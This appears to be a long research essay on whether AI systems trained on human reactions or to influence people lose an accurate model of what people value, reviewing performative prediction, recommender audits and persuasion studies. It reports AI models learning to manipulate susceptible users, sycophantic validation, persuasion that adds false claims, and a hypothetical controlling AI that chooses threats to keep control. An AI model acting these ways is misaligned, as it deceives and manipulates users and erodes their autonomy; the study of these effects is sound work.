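People make the same mistake without computers. In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He doesn't have time to serve everyone properly, so he gives good service to those customers and poor service to the rest, and the tips seem to prove him right.

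Suppose that the waiter can't judge customers, and that 80% of them tip well when they get good service and 40% do when they get poor service. If he predicts that half of his customers will tip well and gives only that half good service, he is right about 80% of them and about 60% of the others, or 70% overall. If he gave everyone good service, 80% of both groups would tip well and he would be right only half of the time. More experience makes him more confident, because his accuracy stays at 70% as long as he treats the two groups differently. He exercises control over tips whenever he acts on his guesses, even though he isn't trying to.

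In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads to behaviour which makes the belief come true (Biggs 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). Psychologists use "behavioural confirmation" for cases in which one person's expectation changes how another person behaves. Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid reported the best-known experiment in 1977. Men talked by telephone with women they had never met, after receiving a photograph that supposedly showed their partner but actually showed someone the researchers had chosen for being attractive or unattractive. Judges who heard only the women's side of the conversations found the women friendlier and more sociable if their partners had seen a photograph of an attractive woman.

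A man who concluded that his partner was friendly was therefore right about how she had behaved with him. But he was wrong to think he had simply discovered this about her, because his own manner had helped produce it. The judges couldn't have corrected him, because they heard the same behaviour.

John Copeland's 1994 experiment tested whether power affects this process by giving one person in each pair power over what happened to the other. People tended to confirm their partner's expectations of them when the partner had the power, but not when they had it themselves. A plausible reason is that people who depend on someone try to keep the conversation pleasant, and so go along with the role that person offers them.

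Experiments on whether powerful people read others badly usually test their attention or skill. Copeland's result suggests a different effect, in which a supervisor could pay full attention and still learn less than a colleague with no authority, because operators act more like the people she takes them for. Her predictions would be right only for what they do in front of her.

The effect is probably small in most everyday settings. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (Jussim, 2015) reviewed research on errors, biases and self-fulfilling prophecies, and concluded that they are real and sometimes powerful, but on average tend to be "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Strangers who talk once on the telephone have no other information about each other, but a supervisor who has worked with an operator for years has seen him in many moods, and he has had many chances to behave in ways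 she didn't expect. Copeland's experiment also assigned power, so it doesn't show what happens when the powerful person wants control.

### Finding out what a forecast does

The waiter could test his judgement by tossing a coin to decide who gets good service. If he writes down the tip he expects, the service he gives and the tip he receives, he can check whether his guesses predict tips among customers who got the same service.

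Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when a forecaster can learn the effects of her forecasts from existing records. Her records must include the forecasts, and often even that isn't enough. If a fixed formula turns each person's characteristics into a forecast, people with the same characteristics always get the same forecast. No amount of data can then separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the characteristics, as with a supervisor whose pressure always follows the same rule.

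Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are good enough:

- The forecasts include some randomness, so similar people get different ones. Some organisations already add random noise to the figures they publish to protect people's privacy, and this would serve the purpose.
- The forecast is a label such as "high risk" or "low risk". People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different labels, so a sudden difference in their outcomes reveals the effect of the label.
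- The forecasting formula is more complicated than the relationship it is meant to capture. If script-following really rises in a straight line with experience but the formula contains a curve, then any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts.

The last two depend on assumptions that the records can't confirm. If the true relationship with experience is curved, the supervisor will mistake the curve for an effect of her forecasts. The comparison at the cut-off is reliable for people close to it, but it applies to everyone only if the effects of the label and of people's characteristics simply add together.

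Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census income data with simulated responses to the forecasts. When one of the three conditions held, a model that took past forecasts into account still predicted well after the forecasting formula changed. When none held, including past forecasts made the model's predictions worse. So a controller that tries to account for its own influence can end up with worse predictions if its data don't allow it to separate that influence from other causes.

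Randomising is also hard in practice. A bank would have to assign interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think regulators wouldn't currently allow. And varying a forecast shows only how people respond to one forecast compared with another. If the supervisor in the worked example announces 60% in one month and 80% in another, she sees rates of 60% and 70% and can work out the line 0.3 + 0.5θ. To learn the undisturbed rate, she has to announce nothing for a while. She can't learn from any pattern of forecasts why the operators respond to them. They might want to fit in, want to please her or fear for their jobs.

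### People who game the model

The operators so far have reacted to forecasts without much thought. Strategic classification covers the case in which people know how a model will judge them and change what it sees in order to get a better result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it as one way of filling in the distribution map. A person whose true characteristics are x shows the model

x(θ) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′),

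where f(x′) is the benefit of the model's decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of appearing as x′. People therefore change their characteristics as long as the benefit is greater than the cost.

Suppose the supervisor promotes every operator who scores at least 70 out of 100 on a measure of call quality, and operators think a promotion is worth the effort of raising their score by up to 20 points. Everyone who would normally score between 50 and 69 now scores exactly 70, and she promotes many people she didn't mean to. If she foresees this, she can require a score of 90 instead. Only those who would normally score 70 or more will reach it, so she promotes the people she wanted.

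She has solved her own problem, but the operators are worse off. Someone who would normally score 70 now has to raise his score by 20 points to get the promotion he already deserved. Researchers call this extra effort a social burden. She has also lost information, because everyone who would normally score between 70 and 90 now looks the same to her. That doesn't affect the promotions, but it would matter if she wanted to know who needed help.

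This solution works only if everyone games the measure in the same way. If some operators don't know about the bar or won't game the measure, an honest operator with a score of 80 fails while a colleague who would normally score 70 gets promoted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several objections to the standard model of behaviour that Jagadeesan and others raised in 2021. The standard model predicts sharp jumps in behaviour that often don't appear in practice. If some people don't game the predictive model, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. And among a broad range of assumptions about behaviour, the standard ones lead to the decision rules that burden people most.

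An operator might raise his score by learning to solve callers' problems or by ending difficult calls before they count, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. If the supervisor assumes that every higher score comes from gaming the formula, she will misjudge the operators who got better at the job.

People can also act together to influence a firm's predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a theorem about a group that makes up a fraction α of a firm's data. The group adds an unusual signal, such as a hidden watermark, to its data and pairs it with the label it wants. If the signal occurs naturally in a fraction ξ of other data, the firm's model will give that label to data with the signal at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α of the time. A group with 1% of the data and a signal that otherwise occurs once in 100,000 cases would succeed at least 99.9% of the time. The model would then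 predict the group's data well because the group had planned it that way. The theorem assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly and that the group can change the labels, though weaker versions hold without these assumptions.

### Who is able to steer

A forecaster can steer people only if they respond to her. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can change a population through its choices. If z(u) is the data point for person u now and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f, then the firm's performative power is

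P = the maximum over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across all people u,

where dist measures how different two data points are. It is a measure of what the firm could do, so a firm can have a great deal of performative power without using it or wanting to.

In the worked example, the supervisor currently announces 60%. If she announced 0%, the rate would fall to 30%, and if she announced 100%, it would rise to 80%. The larger change is 30 percentage points, so her performative power is 0.3, as long as no operator moves in the opposite direction from the others.

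Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that fits the firm's current data best and θ_PO the performatively optimal one. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. No action can move people by more than P on average, so the data under any two actions differ by at most 2P. Switching between them changes the loss of a given model by at most 2LP. The comparison involves two models, which gives 4LP.

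The bound is informative only when performative power is small. For the supervisor, L is 1, so the bound limits her gain to 4 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.2. But her penalty cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and her actual gain is only 0.04. If her power were 0.001, she could gain at most 0.004 and would have little reason to do anything except learn.

Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without performative power to a small seller who has to accept the market price. In a simple model of strategic classification, they found that a monopoly has the most performative power, that tailoring decisions to individuals increases it, and that competition between two firms offering identical services can reduce it to zero. A firm whose customers can easily leave therefore has to predict them as they are, while a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go can also make them easier to predict, for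 example by recommending videos that keep people watching.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much power a search engine might have over a shopping site. An experiment with a browser extension found that consistently moving the first result down could cut its clicks by as much as 66%. They assume the effect on the second result is 20% smaller and cautiously use this lower figure for both positions. They also suppose that 80% of the site's visitors from search come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. That is a large effect on what people click, but it doesn't show whether having this influence makes Google's model of what they want any worse.

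### When steering produces knowledge

The supervisor who announces 100% may understand her operators very well. To choose that forecast by calculation, she has to know that the rate will be 0.3 + 0.5θ. In private, she could say that 80% of calls would follow the script after that announcement, and that 60% would if she announced 60%. Her public forecast is wrong because she chooses it to raise the rate.

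A bystander may know much less about the operators than a supervisor who interferes. Suppose a supervisor has always announced 60% and the operators have always followed the script on 60% of calls. They might be ignoring her forecasts, moving halfway towards them or moving 90% of the way. If she announced 100%, the rate would be 60%, 80% or 96% respectively. The bystander can't tell which, however long he watches, but a supervisor who has tried several forecasts can.

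Tsoy and colleagues simulated a forecaster in this position. It started with no information about how people would respond, so it made extreme forecasts at random for the first four rounds and estimated the response from the results. This gave it an accurate model of people's responses, which it used to choose later forecasts. Those forecasts were still distorted, and they soon settled close to the optimal ones.

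Controllers don't always need such a model. The supervisor could raise her forecast by ten points at a time and keep each change that lowers her average penalty. The penalty would fall by 0.01 each time, from 0.24 to 0.20, and she would reach the same forecast without working out how the operators respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe both machine-learning methods that model people's response and methods that search by trial and error. Trial and error can need many observations. When data are scarce, a method that assumes a particular form for the response can do better, even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. So a controller often has a reason to model its own effects, but the model only has to be good enough to choose an action.

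This makes it risky to judge a controller's knowledge from what it announces or does. The supervisor who calculated her forecast and the one who raised hers by trial and error both announce 100% and get the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each of them privately what operators do after a forecast of 60%, a forecast of 80% and no forecast. The researcher would also have to pay each supervisor for being right, at a point when her answers can no longer influence the operators.

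## What has been measured in AI systems trained on human reactions

Such a test is easier to run on AI systems than on supervisors, because researchers can start with identical copies. They could train one copy of a language model to influence people, another to understand them and a third only to predict them, then make the comparison described in Section 1. No published study seems to have done this.

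Existing studies cover only parts of the question. Some compare how well differently trained models predict behaviour, and others record what a system does to people without testing its model of them.

### Models trained to please and models trained to predict

Chatbot developers first train a "base model" to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images, and they often reward it for answers that people approve of. The base model is roughly equivalent to the agent rewarded only for prediction, and the finished chatbot resembles the controller only loosely.

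Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well both kinds of model predict people. They collected 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. Each model had to predict a participant's responses from the instructions and the earlier part of the session. The lower the probability a model gave to the participant's actual response, the larger the penalty. A probability of 80% gives a penalty of 0.22, and 40% gives 0.92.

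The base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, and in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of these experiments to predict people's responses. It improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it was not trained on.

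Training a model to predict people made it better at predicting them, while training it to be a good assistant made it slightly worse. We would expect this if the hypothesis were true, but a reward for approval can't be the whole explanation. Training for reasoning widened the gap by about as much (0.14), and training on images also produced a gap (0.07). Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and people in experiments often give incorrect ones. The assistants also weren't rewarded for getting anyone to act in a particular way.

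The models did not influence the participants, so the study concerns undisturbed behaviour. Much of that behaviour reveals little about values. In one task, for example, people pressed a key to say whether "seaplane" is an English word.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with versions trained on human approval. They tested the models' predictions against 10,050 higher-stakes decisions by people who bargained, negotiated, bought goods from a seller who might be lying, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 comparisons, and the approval-trained model did better in 22.

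The result reversed when people had no history with each other. Approval-trained models won about four times as many comparisons as base models on games played only once, and about twice as many on choices between lotteries. They also did better on the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues think that training on approval moves a model's predictions towards what people consider right or sensible. That works for simple choices, but in a long game people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Even when the models were told to predict what a human would do, the base model still won 105 of 108 comparisons on the repeated games.

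This makes it harder to say which kind of model represents people's values more accurately. Suppose a man rejects a fair offer because his partner cheated him two rounds earlier, and later wishes he had accepted it. The base model predicts his behavior better, but the approval-trained model may be a better guide to what he cares about. The approval-trained model may also be wrong about both, because it learned the standards of the people who rated its answers, which he may not share. Neither study measured what participants valued.

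*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) offers a way to test whether a model has learned what a user values or only which superficial features they like. Each option a user can choose combines a value with a superficial feature. Someone who always picks honest, formal replies over kind, chatty ones might care about honesty or might just like formality. A researcher can ask the model whether this user would prefer an honest, chatty reply or a kind, formal one. The options seem to express the intended values, since people who learned which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice in 182 of 200 trials.

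### What people watch and what they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, come closer to control. Their developers usually reward them for engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) asked in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* whether a company that cared only about its users' happiness could use engagement to learn what they want. They compare the company to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

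Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side gets an average benefit v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. The impulsive side continues to the next item with probability p, whether or not the deliberate side wants to. They call p the content's "moreishness".

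A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps watching on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items, and loses W on each. The user's expected net benefit S and the expected session length T are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the deliberate side decides not to open the app, so both are zero. The table applies the formulas to a user with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

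| Content | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only how long sessions last can't tell the case in the second row from the case in the third. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

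Content that is harder to stop watching can also be better. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user then benefits most when p is 0.5, watching 11 items for a net benefit of 6. A system that maximises engagement would raise p further, to about 0.9, where the user watches between 18 and 19 items and gets no net benefit.

The company in this model makes its mistake without wanting control. An agent that only predicted session lengths would be equally ignorant of what users want, so by the standard in Section 1 the company has failed to learn rather than degraded its model of users. But the reward for engagement pushes it towards the content for which the mistake is largest. The company could learn more about users' values from how often they come back than from how long they stay, because in this model a user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app.

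Researchers have tested real feeds by asking users what they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 audit of Twitter, now called X. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of them in random order, without knowing which list each tweet came from.

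Users said they wanted to see the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly more (0.06 standard deviations) than the most recent ones. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Yet people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets, according to Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite.

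Twitter rewarded its algorithm for the behaviour it induced in users, while the survey measured something closer to their values. On political tweets, the algorithm served users' stated wishes worse than a list of recent tweets did, despite everything it had recorded about them. Making that list requires no model of users beyond knowing whom they follow.

The algorithm may have been able to identify tweets that users would regret reading, and ranked them highly because they drew replies. The audit doesn't rule this out. Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what they value. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each user had rated highest, the selection was less angry but also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time instead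 of scrolling past them.

A 2026 study of X raises the same objection to how platforms measure interest. Its first author, Ziv Epstein, says platforms in effect assume that "engagement equals values" (Stanford University, 2026). The study found that X's algorithm favours posts that provoke anger and shows more of them to Democrats (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

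Audits of a single moment can't show whether a feed changes what its users want. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied such changes with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll's team trained a separate model on users' past choices to estimate both what the users preferred and how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

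In these simulations, engagement records contained a good deal of information about preferences, and a model trained to extract it succeeded. That doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because the simulated users had no impulses that kept them watching against their wishes. Researchers also know simulated users' true preferences, so they can check the model's answers exactly, which they can't do with real people.

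### Persuading people without knowing much about them

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by AI. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people the model had tried to persuade and a control group.

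Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether information about a participant makes a model more persuasive. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Other versions also used nine facts such as age, gender and political party, either to train the model or to choose its replies. The models moved people by 8.5 points on average without this information and by 0.43 points more with it. No method of using it added more than one point in any experiment.

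Other changes had much larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how far it predicts each would change a person's mind. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only 0.6 points for leading commercial models. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

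Two of the strategies that depend most on the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages the listener to talk about their experiences.

The results suggest that an AI system can influence people considerably with only a rough idea of who they are. As with the supervisor's levers described earlier, a stream of facts works on most people, so the system gains little by telling them apart. But the comparison may understate how much knowing the listener helps. Conversations averaged seven turns, so even a model without background information could learn about people from what they wrote, and the experiment measured only how much extra information helped.

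Hackenburg and colleagues also found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about two percentage points among the freely available models. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making the models more persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims without persuading people significantly more.

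This trade-off concerns claims about the world, so it doesn't show that seeking control degrades a model's understanding of people. A persuader can be wrong about immigration figures and still be right about what its listener values, and nobody asked these models what their listeners valued. The experiments measured induced behaviour, in this case what people said straight after a persuasion attempt. But a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so persuasion had also changed what people thought after the attempt was over.

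Knowing the targets' values seemed to matter more in a third experiment by Moore and colleagues. In the two experiments described in Section 1, the targets were either a program or people playing a role. In the third, they were people acting on their own preferences, which they had reported in a survey beforehand. o3 persuaded its target in 94% of games when it could see the survey answers and 43% when it couldn't. Human persuaders succeeded in 54% of games with the answers and 37% without them.

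These figures for o3 come from only 18 and 23 games, and the difference is no longer significant if the researchers include games they had excluded. If the difference is real, it doesn't have to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because the persuader in the game saw exactly how the target felt about the three things at issue, which is far more useful than knowing someone's age and party.

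The same experiment suggests that persuaders can succeed by changing what people value. Across both conditions, o3 persuaded 66% of its targets. Moore and colleagues calculated that a program with the targets' original preferences, given the same facts, would have switched in only 12% of the games. They think the persuaders probably changed how much weight targets gave to each consideration. If so, o3 may have won some games by changing the preferences that targets had reported in the survey.

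When its targets' values were hidden, o3 asked about what they knew or wanted only 0.6 times per game and disclosed about five facts. The way developers reward persuaders could encourage this. The persuader in *ToMAP* (2025) learned from the change in its listener's attitude after each of its turns, because training it on whole conversations had proved difficult. Since a question doesn't change anyone's mind by itself, this kind of reward gives the persuader no credit for a question that only helps two turns later. *ToMAP* added separate training in modelling the listener, which suggests that the reward did not reliably produce that ability.

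Some of what persuaders learn isn't specific to any listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers rewarded small models for changing the beliefs of one other language model. The small models also became more persuasive with two listeners that weren't used in training. This general skill can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and concluded that AI persuades better than the experts.

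### Picking out the people who want agreement

Training a system on people's reactions can also teach it to tell those people apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

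The systems became better at modelling one trait, how a user reacts to manipulation. The hypothesis would not lead us to expect this improvement in a controller. But a reaction to manipulation belongs with induced behaviour. A system can predict that a user will be grateful for bad advice without being able to predict how the advice will harm him.

The models in that experiment could see the relevant trait in the conversation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the trait is hidden. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users who described their troubles, and rewarded it according to how the user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. These validation-seekers made up about a quarter of users in the existing training set, and Zhang and colleagues varied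 their share from 0% to 50%.

They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was to blame. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters at fault, and 61% of those not at fault, that they were not in the wrong. The 34% figure rose by about three points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and did not change when training included none.

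A model might approve of more people because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it has become readier to approve of everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, which calculates discrimination as

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of blameless posters the model approves of, F is the share of at-fault posters it approves of, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The model's ability to tell the two groups apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is about 0.69 before training. If training raises F from 34% to 50% and d′ stays the same, H has to rise from 61% to about 76%.

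The results came close to that pattern. Discrimination did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, while the threshold for approval fell for everyone, including people who asked to be told if they were wrong. Among posters at fault, training raised the approval rate by 11 points for those who made this request and by 13 points for those who did not.

Some invented numbers show why a system might learn this. Suppose a quarter of users want validation, and agreeing with them raises the reward by 0.40, while agreeing with anyone else lowers it by 0.05. Agreeing with everyone then gains 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0625 per conversation. Agreeing only with the validation-seekers would gain 0.10, so finding out what each user wants would add only 0.0375, a weak incentive when this is hard to detect. In the experiment, users' opening messages revealed little about their goals. A classifier got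 63% right on average across the two groups, where guessing would get 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model that were told each user's goal, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. These versions behaved much as Williams and colleagues' models had. They approved of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not the user was at fault, and approved of other posters who were at fault less often than the untrained model did. The same reward therefore led the model to distinguish between users only when their goal was stated. Whether the goal was stated or hidden, approval did not follow fault more closely than before training.

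This is some of the best evidence on how rewarding a system for people's reactions affects its knowledge, because the researchers changed one feature of the training and measured ability separately from behaviour. It goes against the idea that such a reward makes a system lose knowledge. But the ability that survived was judging who was at fault in a conflict, which is different from knowing what a user cares about. The study came closest to testing knowledge of values when the model was told that the poster wanted honesty, and it mostly behaved as before. The model may have registered the request, but nobody tested that separately.

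The users in training were simulated, and only one family of small models went through the full set of experiments. The effect also appeared in models that other developers had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they were built from to approve of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Common tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not detect the change.

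Williams and colleagues' models gained from telling users apart, while Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders hardly did, probably because their methods have different effects when used on the wrong person. Giving a policy's supporter more facts in its favour does no harm, so a persuader can use them on everybody. Manipulation that pleases a few users may put off the rest, so a system rewarded for everyone's feedback has to learn which users not to manipulate.

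### What a favourable rating contains

All these systems rely on a person's reaction as a sign of what is good for that person. *Who's in Charge?* (Anthropic, 2026) tested that assumption on conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It examined replies that could disempower users, for example by making a personal decision for them. A reply without that risk might refer users back to their own values or ask for their consent first. Users sometimes favourably rated conversations that could disempower them.

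The researchers then examined a preference model, which developers use to score replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce several replies to each, and checked which ones the preference model ranked highest. It sometimes ranked a disempowering reply over a better one. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people may also prefer such replies in the short term.

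A rating given right after a conversation is induced behaviour, because the reply has just influenced the rater. If someone is pleased that Claude told her to leave her husband, her rating doesn't show whether she would have wanted Claude to decide. The preference model could therefore predict ratings accurately and still misrepresent what she values. The prompts were written to provoke the problem, so they don't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

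Ratings also depend on what people believe about the system they are rating. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and someone who thinks it makes mistakes will prefer the longer one. Both want to arrive quickly and safely, but a system that learns only from their choices could conclude that the first person likes danger.

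In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about a system's abilities and found that their stated preferences changed significantly. A company that exaggerated its system's abilities in advertising could therefore change the ratings it trains on without changing anyone's values. The changed ratings would affect a system trained to understand people as much as one trained to influence them, if both learn from the same ratings.

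The texts a model is trained on also shape its picture of people, whatever its developers reward. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained one version of the language model Qwen3-32B on documents that described users of AI assistants as well-meaning, and another on documents that described them as ill-intentioned. Each version's estimates of users' motives moved towards the descriptions it had read. The two versions still disagreed after they were told in a message that their training had contained false information, and descriptions of ill-intentioned users had an effect even when they made up only 1% of the training text. A model could therefore come to expect ill intent from its users without having tried to influence them.

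## What follows for building AI that learns human values

An AI system's model of people affects them only if the system acts on it. We therefore have to distinguish the model a system holds, which is everything it has learned about people, from the model it acts on, which is the part that affects its choices.

A language model trained on millions of novels, letters and advice columns may have a good model of what people value. If its developers then reward it for how long people talk to it, that knowledge affects its replies only where it makes conversations longer. Similarly, the chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained to comfort people could still identify who was at fault but approved of everyone more readily.

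Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) draw the same distinction for a helpful machine in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. Its goal should always be to get her what she wants, and learning about her should only make it better at that.

The hypothesis is about a system's model of people, so it could be true of a harmless system and false of a dangerous one. Researchers can test what is in that model by questioning the system, but to test whether the system acts on it, they have to change a fact about the person and see whether the system's behaviour changes. For example, if a travel assistant books the same hotel for a user who cares most about quiet and for one who cares most about price, it isn't using whatever information it has about that difference.

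### Whether a controlling AI would do harm by mistake

If seeking control makes an AI system misjudge what people value, the system might harm them by mistake, but only if it is trying to serve them. A system whose only goal is to get operators to read out a script would treat them no better if it understood them perfectly, because it doesn't have their good as a goal. Mistakes about values matter more in a system with mixed rewards, such as an assistant whose developers rewarded it partly for helping people and partly for keeping them engaged.

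In such a system, a small mistake can be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied systems that assume people want something for its own sake when they do it only as a means to something else. To adapt their example, suppose a woman loves short trips abroad and dislikes airports. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day at the airport −1 and a day abroad 20. On each ordinary day, her assistant has a 1% chance of arranging a trip. If it always tries, an average cycle of 102 days has 100 ordinary days, one at the airport and one abroad, so she averages 19/102, or about 0.19, per day.

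Now suppose the assistant has noticed that she goes to the airport whenever she can, and wrongly scores an airport day as +1. It has everything else right, including how much she enjoys the trips. By its scoring, arranging trips averages 21/102, or about 0.21 per day, while keeping her at the airport scores 1 per day. So it keeps her at the airport, and she gets −1 every day, the worst possible result in the example.

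Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and chances to reach it are rare enough. They also proved that a common method of learning from people's choices can produce this confusion. If people judge each step by where it leads, the method learns how promising each situation is and treats that as how much people enjoy being in it. The first proof covers only their simple example, though they expect similar problems wherever a system can prolong an unpleasant step towards a rare reward.

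A system that has never sought control can also mistake people's means for their ends. But control could make this mistake more common, because people under control do so many things as a means. If an operator keeps to the script only to keep his job, a system that learned from his supervisor's records might try to please him with more scripted work. Nobody seems to have tested whether systems trained to influence people make this mistake more often than others do.

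### Whether misjudging people would cost it control

Researchers dispute whether advanced AI would seek power. If it did, its ignorance of the people it controlled might give them some protection, since it could be as unprepared for a revolt as the governments that fell in 1989.

However, a mistake about people's values weakens control only if those values affect whether the control works. A controller that is unsure what people value can use force instead. Suppose an AI system can control an operator either by giving him what it thinks he wants, which takes 1 unit of resources, or by threatening him, which takes 3. The threat always works, but the gift works only if the system has judged him correctly, and each failure loses the system another 20 units. If it judges correctly 95% of the time, the gift takes 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units on average, so it uses gifts. If it judges correctly only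 80% of the time, the gift takes 5 units on average, so it uses threats. The system with the worse model uses more resources and treats the operator more harshly, but it keeps control.

A system that detects it is losing control over people also has a reason to find out why. It may already have learned much of what it needs from texts that people wrote before it had power over them, just as data from freer countries improved the censorship systems that Yang studied. Such knowledge goes out of date as people change, so a controller is most likely to lose its position through misjudgement when hidden discontent spreads faster than the controller can learn about it. Human rulers have lost power this way, but it would be unwise to rely on this as a safeguard against AI.

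### Whether it would confirm its own mistakes

A system that influences people and then learns from them may treat the effects of its influence as proof that it was right. Suppose a user would choose a long film over short videos on 60% of evenings, but her assistant wrongly estimates 30% and chooses what to offer her based on that. Over a month, her taste moves halfway towards the estimate, to 45%. The assistant then retrains on what she watched and estimates 45%. The new estimate is correct, but half of the original 30-point gap closed because her taste changed. After that, her taste and the estimate stay the same, and each month's records match the estimate.

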